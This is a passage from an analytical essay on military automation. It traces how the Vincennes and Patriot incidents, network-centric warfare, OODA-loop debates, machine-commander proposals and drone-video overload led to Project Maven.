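Fogarty leaned towards human error under stress as the explanation. He found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Navy medical specialists suggested that the man reporting the altitude had become so sure he was tracking an F-14 that he unconsciously made the evidence fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty nevertheless recommended no punishment. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the altitude report might have been decisive and censured the air-warfare adviser for passing it on unchecked. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the report had been decisive, and the Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported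 that Crowe stressed the severe strain on everyone involved.

The frigate USS Sides, about 33 km away, provides some support for this view. It did not have Aegis, but its captain correctly judged that the aircraft was no threat, and two of his crew recalled identifying it as a flight carrying pilgrims. However, the Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

There is also a good case for blaming the design. Fogarty's second explanation for the altitude reports was that the man was reading out the distance and others took it for the altitude, or that he confused the two himself. As the airliner came in from 15 nautical miles to 10, it climbed from about 11,000 feet to 12,950. Anyone who heard "fifteen, fourteen, thirteen" and thought of thousands of feet would have pictured an aircraft diving at the ship. An "ascending" label on the large screen could have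 corrected this, and Crowe recommended that the Navy look into adding one. The voice circuits were also overloaded, and the radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing. A 1992 thesis republished by The Black Vault also looks beyond stress to the crew's organisation and situation.

The two explanations are compatible, since stress makes mistakes more likely and good design helps people catch them, but they lead to different remedies. If the crew was the problem, Fogarty's remark about relying on the computer's data sounds like an argument for letting the computer decide.

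That argument is weaker than it looks, because a computer with the same rules might have reached the same decision without any error. Aegis tracked the airliner's altitude, but its radar could not distinguish a large aircraft from a small one, and Crowe pointed out that no sensor data clearly ruled out an F-14. He thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 report, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching from a military airfield and ignoring warnings.

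The crew really was short of time, partly because of where the ship was. Crowe acknowledged that operating close to an airfield took away much of the extra warning that Aegis's long-range radar was supposed to provide. In 1992 he also confirmed that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. He had defended sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf as the best protection against Iran's land-based anti-ship missiles. One of Fogarty's remedies, which needed no new technology, was for airliners to cross the Gulf above 25,000 feet, where a ship would be unlikely to consider them a threat.

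### How Patriot came to fire by itself

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s missile defence system. Safeguard was meant to destroy Soviet warheads at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when almost any risk would have been acceptable. Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft. When the Army began using Patriot in 1984, its official guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

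That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews turned on automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the calculations were too complex and the time too short for a person to take part in each step. Scientists later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped, but the Army came away very confident in the system. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says its culture came to stress "trusting the system without question". Tests had shown that the software sometimes mistook one kind of target for another. The developers did not fully fix this, and crew training did not cover it.

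Hawley (1994) warned in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* that operators of automated air defences could lose their skills and their awareness of the situation. Yet after 1991 the Army gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

### The friendly-fire incidents of 2003

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people.

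The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew was allowed to fire at such missiles in self-defence. The British inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, rather than only the types Iraq was likely to have. The Register (2004) reports that the inquiry also blamed a fault in the aircraft's identification system and an inexperienced crew that relied heavily on technology. MIT Technology Review explains that Patriot displays its conclusions as icons, so the operators saw a missile symbol, much as Petrov saw the word "launch".

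Commanders responded by adding a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. On 2 April this check failed, in a sequence that Hawley reconstructs:

1. Radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. No missile was there.
2. The officer directing the battalion ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted them to prepare.
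3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own radar and found an American F/A-18 instead.

The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The accident is also a good example of what Perrow meant. The standby rule was a sensible precaution, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order to get ready launched the interceptor.

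None of these accounts gives the exact number of seconds either crew had. In automatic mode a crew usually has about fifteen seconds, which is enough time to press a button but very little time to find out that a track is false.

The Defense Science Board (2005) identified three main weaknesses. The electronic identification system performed very badly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft did not share a picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a war with only nine missile engagements and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

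The same software can be acceptable in one war and dangerous in another, partly because the share of engagements against friendly aircraft depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500, but American crews carried out only eleven engagements, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, the share would have been about 0.2%.

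Training made things worse. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had spent twelve years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". Bainbridge had predicted this kind of loss, though here the Army's choice of what to practise was as much to blame as the automation. Army investigators also criticised training built on "rote drills". Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley to study the incidents, described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

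Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Army later taught crews to question the system and added checks before firing. But in 2017 Hawley reported that training was not much longer than before, that soldiers still moved on before they became really proficient, and that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script.

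### Why some defences have to be automatic

The same war provides evidence for automation. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight definite successes and one probable one, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The Iraqi missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had in 1991, so this was not the hardest possible test.

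After the second accident, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' right to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took them out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. By luck, no more missiles came. Restoring human approval would have prevented a third friendly-fire incident, but might also have let a missile through.

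Operators have even less time with the guns that serve as a ship's last defence. The American Phalanx can search for a missile, track it and fire without an operator. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used one to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile from Yemen that had come within about 1.6 km. At 250 metres a second, it would have hit the ship in a little over six seconds. The Stark had a Phalanx too, but it was on standby when the Iraqi missiles struck. On the Vincennes, the one working Phalanx was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting on, which kept it ready but prevented it from firing.

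Automation is also easier to justify for these guns because their job is narrower. They fire only at objects that are very close and approaching fast, and few airliners fly like that. An area defence such as Patriot must classify objects much farther away, with more time but more ambiguous evidence.

The people who documented Patriot's failures accepted the capacity argument. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco wrote in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005) that modern air defence was too demanding to manage without automation. Hawley later made the same point about mass missile attacks, and warned that operators who trust the machine too little can also cause a defence to fail. He objected to using an automatic mode outside the conditions it suited, with crews who did not understand it.

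### Authority without control

Pentagon rules required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot, but Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met as long as somebody was sitting at the controls. The two cases show that a person can be at the controls and still have little control over the system.

Some of the people in charge lacked information. The admiral commanding the task force agreed to the Vincennes's plan to fire, as long as it warned the aircraft first, but he had no usable data link and could not check what the ship told him. Others lacked time. Rogers had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide, during a gun battle. The Patriot crews lacked the skill to recognise a false track, because the Army had never properly taught them. Fixing one of these problems would not have been enough, since an extra minute,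 for example, would have done little to help a Patriot operator who had learned to trust the icon on the screen.

The crews also made opposite mistakes. The Patriot crews trusted a computer that was wrong, a clear case of automation bias, which researchers have since studied in people who receive recommendations from AI. The Vincennes crew trusted one another instead of the computer's data, which were right. Telling operators to rely more on the computer would therefore have helped the Vincennes crew but hurt the Patriot crews, and telling them to rely on it less would have done the reverse. Both needed a quick way to tell whether a particular report was true.

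Bainbridge argued that if people are to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even when this is less efficient. That is impossible when a missile is six seconds away, but the crew of the Vincennes had seven minutes from the first radar contact, which was long enough for someone to check the aircraft's altitude.

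## Faster than human command, 1990s to 2021

The argument for letting Phalanx or Patriot fire by itself is that an incoming missile will arrive within seconds. During the 1990s, American officers began to apply the same reasoning to command as a whole. They expected entire battles to speed up and came to see the time a commander spent deciding as a weakness an enemy could exploit.

### Network-centric warfare

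The US Navy developed the most influential version of this idea. Ships and aircraft had traditionally relied mainly on their own sensors when fighting. In network-centric warfare, data links would connect sensors, commanders and weapons so that all of them could use the same information. Vice Admiral Cebrowski, who was responsible for the Navy's command systems, explained the concept to Congress in *Statement of Vice Admiral A. K. Cebrowski* (1997). He said that time was the most important thing about having better information, in business or in combat. He argued that an early, well-placed effort would change the situation so quickly that the enemy lost its options, and he called this "speed of command".

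The Pentagon set out the reasoning in a 2001 report to Congress, which AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, summarises roughly as follows:

1. A well-networked force shares more information.
2. Sharing improves the information and gives everyone a common picture of the situation.
3. With a common picture, units can coordinate without waiting for orders, and command becomes faster.
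4. The force becomes much more effective.

Cebrowski's main example was the Navy's response to a then-recent crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Officers planned much more quickly because they used e-mail, video conference and shared graphics instead of formal text messages. Commanders on the scene could plan and act at the same time and had fewer questions about what their superiors wanted. The network made people faster without replacing them. Much of the earlier delay had evidently come from how officers communicated, not from how fast they could think. Cebrowski also wanted fewer levels of command, which is a form of redesign.

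The second step is the weak point. Suppose twenty ships each send out six reports an hour. If every ship receives all the others' reports, each crew gets 114 an hour, or almost two a minute. The network gives crews better information, but it also creates a new problem, the volume of reports, which then becomes a reason to automate.

Hammes, in *War Isn't A Rational Business*, criticised a 1998 article in which Cebrowski and John Garstka expected enemies to be so outmatched that they would have to submit. Some of the article's evidence came from business. A shop with better sales data may well beat its competitors, but they do not normally jam its tills or send it thousands of false orders. Smith, in *Network-Centric Warfare*, asked what the network was for and why it justified giving up other military capabilities to pay for it.

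The Pentagon nevertheless adopted the concept widely. Its Office of Force Transformation, which Cebrowski had led, published a guide to putting it into practice in January 2005, according to *Network Centric Warfare*. The guide's supporters pointed to the rapid campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq. But Patriot's friendly-fire incidents in Iraq showed that the network was still incomplete, and a better one might have helped the crews recognise friendly aircraft. The larger promise, according to World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon*, was that networks would remove the "fog of war", the uncertainty commanders normally face. The insurgency in Iraq soon showed that they were far from doing so, since a network could not easily distinguish insurgents from civilians.

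### The dispute over Boyd

Supporters of network-centric warfare often said it would let American forces "get inside" the enemy's OODA loop. John Boyd had given them good reason to think in terms of speed. According to Spinuzzi's (2015) review of Boyd's briefing *Patterns of Conflict*, Boyd began with air combat, where the aircraft that can gain and lose energy more quickly has the advantage. He concluded from this that armed forces should operate "at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries".

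Suppose one side completes its loop in 20 minutes and the other needs 60. By the time the slower side acts on what it observed at the start, its opponent has already acted at 20 and 40 minutes, so the slower side's order fits a situation that no longer exists. If this continues, the slower side falls further behind. On this reading, the obvious aim is to shorten every step, and the human steps are usually the longest.

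Boyd's later work gave much more weight to orientation, the step in which people work out what their observations mean. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, points out that the familiar circle of four equal steps leaves out most of Boyd's final version, in which culture, experience, training and new information all shape orientation. Orientation then affects what people notice, which options they consider and how they act, often without a separate decision. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, adds that Boyd also wanted to damage the opponent's orientation by spreading confusion and mistrust.

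American experience in Vietnam fits this broader reading. Raska notes that the Sparrow, an advanced air-to-air missile, succeeded less than 12% of the time. The Navy responded in 1969 with Top Gun, a school that gave pilots realistic practice in air combat, and their performance improved greatly. They had become better at understanding a fight, while their reflexes presumably stayed the same.

The crew of the Vincennes went through their decision loop fast enough, but they still mistook an airliner for an F-14. If they had completed each cycle in half the time, they might only have fired sooner.

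Johnson argues that "rapid looping" treats war as a game with fixed rules. He thinks machine learning works well on narrow tasks with good data, such as logistics and sorting satellite images, but becomes unreliable when data is scarce or the enemy deliberately corrupts it. He also doubts that an armed force can cleanly separate machine prediction from human judgment. When a commander sees only what the software has selected and isn't told what it left out, the software has already made part of the decision.

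Some of Johnson's case has weakened since 2022. He thought machines lacked the creativity to handle new situations, but AI has become much better at solving unfamiliar problems. His argument is stronger on questions such as how many soldiers' lives an objective is worth, or when a country should seek peace. The answers depend on what a government and its people want, so a machine could not settle them just by reasoning better.

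Boyd cared about orientation but also recommended speed. Even so, by his standard, a machine or a person gains nothing by acting quickly on a mistaken picture of the situation. Some critics think his loop is too vague to test in any case.

### McClure's machine commander

In *Technology and Command*, McClure (2000), a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, took the speed argument further than Cebrowski had. He expected the demand for quick decisions to "far outpace the capability of the human brain". He asked the armed forces to consider a "machine commander" that would make command decisions and carry them out instead of advising a person.

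McClure tried to explain why delegation would not solve the problem. American forces preferred to tell junior commanders what to achieve and let them choose how. He thought this worked when resources were plentiful. After the Cold War the forces were smaller, so they could less easily tolerate units that acted independently and wasted ammunition. He cited experiments in which troops with fewer levels of command above them used up precision weapons too quickly. He concluded that senior commanders would want to direct everything themselves, but that no person could absorb enough information to do so.

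This supplies the premise the capacity argument usually lacks, but there is little evidence for it. A commander can limit waste by giving each unit a quota of precision weapons, which might be a poor solution in some battles but is much simpler than replacing the commander.

McClure based his machine on technology that already existed or was under development. Supercomputers would provide the brain, combat simulations and planning software the "mind", and military networks the nerves. He noted that one supercomputer weighed about 48 tonnes and cost $94 million, and expected machines several hundred times faster by 2004. Computers reached that speed in 2008, but the software for a general commander did not follow.

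He thought a machine would have practical advantages. The armed forces could copy it, so a backup could take over immediately, and officers could retrain it through war games. It could also use details that designers left off people's displays to keep them simple, such as gaps in sensor coverage. An obvious alternative would be to show commanders those gaps.

McClure's precedents were Phalanx, Patriot and a planned aircraft that would shoot down missiles with a laser. All three were defences against fast weapons, so they did not show that a machine could run a campaign, which requires weighing political aims, supplies and the condition of the troops.

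McClure took the objections seriously. He could not say how a machine would take responsibility for deaths or by what legal authority it would command. He also doubted that it could tell from soldiers' voices and eyes whether they were confident or only pretending to be. His final safeguard was a person with a kill switch, though he admitted this assumed the person would recognise the problem in time. He had already said that Phalanx reacted too quickly for human intervention to matter. Wiener had raised the same difficulty forty years earlier.

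### Adams on the decline of human decisions

The best-known statement of the wider claim is *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), by Thomas Adams, a retired lieutenant colonel who had specialised in intelligence for US Army special operations forces. It appeared in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College.

Adams began with the idea that war had always taken place in "human space", the part of the world that people can perceive with their senses. Gunpowder let soldiers throw things harder, but they still threw them at enemies they could see or hear. Adams saw radar as a step out of human space, because crews could fire at an aircraft that was only a green mark on a screen. He saw further steps in cruise missiles, which carried out whole missions without a pilot, and in Phalanx, which could find, track and shoot at a target by itself.

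He named several trends that would complete the process. Weapons were becoming faster, smaller and more numerous, and they would make the battlefield too complex for people to direct. Information systems would add more data than people could handle. He thus combined the speed, volume and complexity versions of the capacity argument.

Adams did not think people would formally give up command. Mann (2001), in *Bush Sees Long Future For Autonomous Weapons*, reports Adams's view that weapons would become "intelligence agents" that would search for targets, analyse them, help decide on an attack, choose the munitions and report the result. A person might still approve each attack but would rely on the machine for nearly everything he knew about it. Adams added that the difference between a machine that assists with the decision and one that makes it "is a matter of programming". An armed force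 could therefore remove the person from the decision by changing the software, without buying a new weapon.

He also thought that direct human control might become a handicap, since a weapon that waited for its operator could lose to one that did not. People would keep the large decisions, such as whether to fight and for what purpose, but would depend on automated information even for those. *Moths to the Flame*, a book from the 1990s, had similarly argued that people would make one momentous choice, to start the war, and would then have "little real control" over the many choices their machines made.

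The article is mainly a prediction. Adams expected the change because of trends already under way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted that technology could equip soldiers but never replace them. Adams was sceptical, and replied that computers were nowhere near their theoretical limits. That answers only part of their point, because governments still have to choose to replace soldiers once more powerful computers make it possible.

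The argument is also somewhat circular. Adams thought automated information systems were the main cause of the loss of human control. If so, the armed forces created much of the problem by buying these systems, though they would have less control over what an enemy bought.

Military automation advanced more slowly than Adams expected. In 2000 a Senate committee had set a goal that a third of deep-strike aircraft should be unmanned within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen, which Adams treated as a long step towards automated war. The first deadline had been missed by the time *Parameters* reprinted his article in 2011, and the second was missed later. The Army had cancelled its main programme for networked and robotic ground vehicles in 2009. The United States bought large numbers of drones, but crews flew the armed ones by remote control and people chose the targets.

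Adams was closer to the truth about decision support, since software such as the Pentagon's Project Maven later helped to find and analyse targets. But twenty-two years after his article, *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023) still placed the removal of human decision-makers in the future. The delay shows that a weapon can be technically possible long before an armed force trusts it or wants to pay for it, but it does not prove Adams wrong about where the trend leads.

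### From the Third Offset to the 2021 commission

Robert Work, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017, made AI central to a plan called the Third Offset. American planners had relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s to offset the Soviet Union's larger army, and on precision weapons and stealth from the 1970s. Work wanted a third advantage because China and Russia now had precision weapons too.

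Work made two separate arguments. The first was that people should decide when to use lethal force, but that forces under attack "at machine speeds" needed machines to protect them. His examples of such attacks included missiles, cyberattacks and electronic jamming. This extends the older air-defence argument to some new threats.

The second was about command in general, where Work wanted people and machines to decide together. He liked to cite a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computer help. Chess programs now play better without a human partner, so the example is weaker than it was. People may still add something in war, which differs from chess, but the tournament isn't evidence of that. The think tank CNAS (2017) used Work's phrase "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming" when it introduced a study of Patriot's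 accidents, and suggested that the armed forces learn from them before adding more autonomy.

John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, went further in a 2017 article that popularised the term "hyperwar". They imagined a war in which machines completed the OODA loop almost instantly and people took hardly any part. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* uses nearly the same definition, with human decisions "almost entirely absent from the OODA loop". The definition covers war as a whole, although the examples that make it plausible are mostly missiles, drones and cyberattacks.

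In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, published its final report. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was its chair and Work was vice-chair. The commission wrote that facing an AI-equipped enemy without using AI would be "an invitation to disaster". It expected attacks to leave people seconds instead of minutes to decide and to "tax the limits of human cognition". It concluded that people would need AI to help them defend against drone swarms, missiles, cyberattacks and disinformation.

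The passage is about defence, and its argument is persuasive for missiles and many cyberattacks. It fits disinformation less well, because a false story usually spreads over hours or days and the main difficulty is volume. The commission's recommendations were much broader. It wanted the armed forces to be ready to use AI throughout their work by 2025, including in planning and logistics. There may be good reasons for that, such as cost or better plans, but the speed of missiles doesn't justify it. The commission made an exception for nuclear weapons, saying that only people should authorise their use.

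The broader claim was already common by then. Common Dreams (2020) published a critic's account of strategists who wanted machines to take over work at senior command levels. The strategists expected battles that once lasted days or weeks to end in hours or even minutes.

### Chinese arguments

Chinese officers were making similar claims, though many Western readers know them mainly through American reports. The best-known example is the "battlefield singularity", a phrase Elsa Kania used as the title of a 2017 report on China's military use of AI. She took it from Chinese military writers, including Chen Hanghui of a Chinese army college, who expected combat to become too fast for the human brain to keep up, so that people would have to hand many decisions to machines. These were essays by individual officers, not statements of Chinese policy.

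Official documents were more cautious. China's 2019 defence white paper said that war was moving towards "informationised" warfare, which is based on networks and data, and that "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI plays a large part in weapons, analysis and command, was on the horizon. It did not say that machines should take over from commanders.

Johnson describes a more direct 2022 article in *PLA Daily*, the official military newspaper. Its authors expected AI to automate the loop for autonomous weapons, as part of a broader trend of machines replacing human observation, judgement and action. They also stressed training and the connection between people and machines. Johnson criticises them for ignoring how this automation would affect strategy, and makes the same criticism of a Pentagon plan to link sensors and commanders across all the services.

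A different Chinese argument began in about 2015, when the Chinese military press started criticising some commanders for "five incapables". It said these commanders could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Dennis Blasko, a former American military attaché in Beijing, gives the list in a 2019 article.

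Analysts of the Chinese military have connected its interest in software that could assess a situation and suggest a plan with its doubts about its officers. Those doubts do not depend on war having become faster, because an officer who judges a situation poorly under time pressure may do no better with hours to think. The direct remedy is better training, which China's leaders also demanded. But realistic training is slow, and China had not fought a major war since 1979, so the software was attractive.

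Command aids could help with some of these weaknesses. A program can show an inexperienced officer an option they missed or calculate whether troops will arrive in time. But an officer who cannot judge the situation will also struggle to notice when the program gets it wrong. Patriot's crews had this problem in 2003 with a system that had a much narrower task.

### Why planning can be slower than fighting

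Boyd himself supplied one reply to the claim that all command must speed up. In a passage that Johnson quotes, he observed that a loop takes longer at higher levels because it covers more units and more issues. The faster rhythm below must fit within the slower one above, or the force loses cohesion. McClure described a similar design, although he preferred the machine commander. One loop would plan and a faster one would carry out the plan, with the commander working mainly in the planning loop.

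A calculation shows how much less there is to gain from instant decisions at the higher levels. The times are invented for illustration:

| Task | Deciding | Carrying it out | Gain if decisions took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting down a missile | 20 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 times faster |
| Moving a brigade to attack | 3 hours | 12 hours | 1.25 times faster |
| Sending a division overseas | 2 days | 30 days | 1.07 times faster |

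Lorries and ships travel at the same speed however quickly a computer finishes the plan. A headquarters that changed its orders every few minutes could slow the brigade down, since units would keep turning round before they had completed the previous order. Faster planning could still let staff compare more plans in the same three hours, or give units more time to prepare. In either case, a person would have time to read the plan and reject it.

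*Automation and the Future of Command and Control* quotes the Marine Corps' main manual, which held that "a military decision is not merely a mathematical computation". *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* criticizes the pursuit of speed more broadly, calling it an "unquestioned orthodoxy" that has made the country less resilient because people have come to depend on digital systems that an enemy can disrupt. A slower method that still works when the network fails may be worth keeping.

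But the slow loop sometimes has to speed up. If an enemy's drones can destroy a brigade in an hour, a headquarters that reviews its plan once a day will respond too late. Johnson also doubts that limiting AI to tactical decisions would keep its effects tactical. A defensive system that shoots down another country's aircraft in a few seconds could start a crisis before any government has met. Leaders who wanted to keep the strategic decision for themselves would have to make part of it beforehand, by deciding where the system could operate and what it could shoot at.

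## Too much to examine: drone video and target production, 2004 to 2024

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American intelligence staff struggled mainly with the amount of drone video they had to watch. The Air Force's drone video rose from 4,806 hours in 2001 to 327,384 hours in 2011, a 68-fold increase, according to The Verge's *US Air Force looks to ESPN for tips on analyzing drone footage* (2012), which cites USA Today. Watching the 2011 footage without a break would have taken one person 37 years.

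The Air Force planned its drone fleet in patrols, each using several aircraft to keep one camera over an area day and night. In a 2012 report on video analysis, RAND researchers wrote that a single patrol could require up to 192 people, 30 of them video analysts. The official standard was seven people on shift for each camera. Keeping seven people on shift around the clock takes 1,176 hours of work a week, or about thirty people working forty hours each. The larger sites usually had three or four on shift. For *Military Is Deluged in Intelligence From Drones*, Drew (2010) watched a team of three at work. One analyst never looked away from the screen and called out possible threats, while the other two sent warnings to troops through chat rooms and saved the most valuable images.

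Security guards often watch several screens at once, so RAND asked whether Air Force analysts could do the same. The best evidence came from British experiments in the early 1970s, in which people watched staged prison footage and pressed a button when they saw something suspicious.

| Screens per person | Incidents noticed |
|---|---|
| 1 | All |
| 4 or 9 | 83–84% |
| 16 | 64% or less |

The capacity argument depends on a human limit of this kind, and the task was close to analysts' real work. As long as people had to watch every feed live, the Air Force could not manage with far fewer analysts without missing things.

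### The 117,000 analysts

The Air Force was also about to add cameras that covered much larger areas. One, Gorgon Stare, could supply ten or more video feeds from a single aircraft, and its planned successor could supply 65. RAND reported a forecast that the number of feeds would grow from fewer than 60 to nearly 4,000 by 2015. At 30 analysts for each of 3,900 feeds, the Air Force would need 117,000 people, about a third of its active-duty strength.

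RAND called this total "fictitious" and a "scare number", because it was based on giving every picture from the same camera its own full crew, day and night. Using real crew sizes would halve the total, but that would still be far too many people. RAND wanted the Air Force to decide which pictures somebody had to watch live, and to base its staffing on the intelligence troops needed. It also suggested organising analysts by area instead of by aircraft, with all the video from an area on a shared display. Some of these ideas came from reality-television crews, who follow many cameras for weeks at a time. Software that recognised targets might eventually help more, but it was not ready.

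Lieutenant General Larry James, the Air Force's intelligence chief, gave a similar figure as a forecast. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Let the Machine do It*, he cited a RAND study as finding that the service would need more than 100,000 analysts by 2016, and concluded, "We have to let the machine do all that." He had about 6,000 at the time, according to another article in the magazine. General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the same point about a single drone. According to The Washington Times (2010), he described the analysts' work as watching "Death TV" and said he needed 19 of them for a Predator with existing sensors and 2,000 for one with next-generation sensors.

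Forecasts of data storage had a similar weakness. JASON's *Data Analysis Challenges* (2008), a study by a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, examined a prediction that military sensors might produce a yottabyte of data, or 10²⁴ bytes, by 2015. Storing one byte for every square metre of the Earth's surface, every second for a hundred years, would take 1.6 yottabytes. The study called the forecasts "not credible". The chart behind the prediction stacked imagined future sensors on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies their outputs instead of adding them. The prediction also assumed that somebody needed all the data. Particle physicists and astronomers faced huge volumes too, but they worked out what their research required and filtered out much of the rest.

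### How much of the overload was a choice?

The armed forces had considerable control over both how much video they collected and how many people they had to handle it. General Robert Kehler, the head of Strategic Command, said in 2011 that "we" were collecting 1,500% more data than five years earlier, while "our head count has barely risen". Defense One's *Big data poses big challenge for military intelligence* (2012) adds that tight budgets had persuaded many officials that technology would be simpler than hiring more analysts.

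The Pentagon was buying sensors quickly. Defense Secretary Robert Gates created a task force to get the newest ones to Afghanistan without the usual contracting delays, and a defence review raised the Air Force's goal from 50 patrols to 65. The Defense Science Board's *Integrating Sensor-Collected Intelligence* (2008) had already warned, in a heading, that "More Sensors Alone Are Not the Answer". Much of the data went unreviewed. Staffs in the war zones, often numbering in the thousands, sorted through material that networks broadcast in bulk, an example of the "supply-push" system that the Marines associated with overload. The board wanted each sensor to label its data with the time and place so that analysts could search for what they needed.

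Commanders had good reasons to want more video. It helped them catch people burying roadside bombs, and Drew reported that most were reluctant to send a convoy out without an armed drone watching the road. Demand rose again during the campaign against Islamic State. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Reaping the rewards* (2015) quotes a drone commander who called the demand "insatiable".

The overload was also narrower than Lieutenant General David Deptula, James's predecessor, suggested in 2010 when he warned that the Air Force would soon be "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* (Air Force Magazine, 2012) repeated the line above its charts. Drew found that analysts watched every second of the live footage and kept up with the most urgent work. They fell behind on the archive, where they hoped to find patterns in insurgent activity but had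 used only a small fraction of the video. The Air Force was also hiring, and planned to add 2,500 analysts to an operation of about 4,000 people.

Nobody had established how useful the extra video was. Lieutenant General Bob Otto, a later Air Force intelligence chief, said in 2015 that the service had measured its drone operations in flight hours since 2001. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Embracing Problem Solving in ISR Analysis* quotes him asking, "is it doing any good? Nobody can tell us that answer." Otto also wanted to cut the patrols from 65 to 60. The same magazine's *How Do You Spell Relief* quotes him as saying this would bring staffing into balance. He was mainly concerned there about a shortage of pilots, but fewer patrols would also have produced less video.

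The analysts did have more video than they could examine, but largely because the armed forces had bought cameras faster than they had paid for people or software to use them. JASON had complained of this imbalance in 2008.

### Project Maven

In 2010 software could not reliably pick out trucks and armed men in drone video. An industry executive told The Washington Times that this would be feasible within three years, but it took about seven.

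Robert Work, who had made AI central to the Third Offset, founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017. In the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he justified it by the department's need to keep its advantage over increasingly capable rivals and to turn an "enormous volume of data" into useful intelligence quickly. The team's first job was to automate part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State, adding new software to existing systems in 90-day stages. He expected this to reduce the burden on analysts. His two-page memorandum gave no figures for the shortage of analysts and did not consider collecting less data.

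Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, thought the alternative of adding 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

Allen (2017) explained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as the first software reached the field, why the Pentagon had started with video. Outside experts had advised it to find a narrow problem with plenty of data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. Much of the analysts' work fitted that description. They counted cars and people on a screen and typed the totals into a spreadsheet or slide.

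The software replaced part of this work in the following way:

1. People went through archived drone footage and labelled more than 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories of object.
2. Engineers used the labelled images to train a neural network, a program that adjusts itself until its answers match the examples.
3. Analysts tried early versions and told the engineers what was going wrong.
4. On new video, the finished software drew a box around each object it recognised and recorded its position on the ground.
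5. The analyst checked the boxes, decided which objects mattered and reported them.

In a later budget document, the Department of Defense listed people, vehicles and weapons as examples of what the software detected, classified and tracked. It requested $221 million for 2020, about three times the $70 million that Allen gave as the project's original cost.

Suppose a camera films 10,000 vehicles, 10 of which are the type an analyst is looking for, and the software classifies 99% of vehicles correctly. It will find nearly all of the 10 and wrongly flag about 100 others. The analyst then has about 110 vehicles to check instead of 10,000, but about nine out of ten alerts are false.

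Analysts began using the first version on real missions in December 2017, just over six months after the project was funded. Allen reported strong praise from them but gave no figures for errors or time saved. The software had been trained on video from other parts of the Middle East and needed further training to work in the trial area. Allen did not expect Maven to save money on salaries, because the thousands of people who analysed drone video had plenty of more valuable work to do. At this stage, the software was supposed to let the same staff examine more.

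### From video to targets

Google built some of the early software. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against the contract, and in June 2018 the company announced it would not renew it. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over and developed what became the Maven Smart System. *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay by Artificial Bureaucracy that is highly critical of the system, uses product demonstrations and training material to describe how it works.

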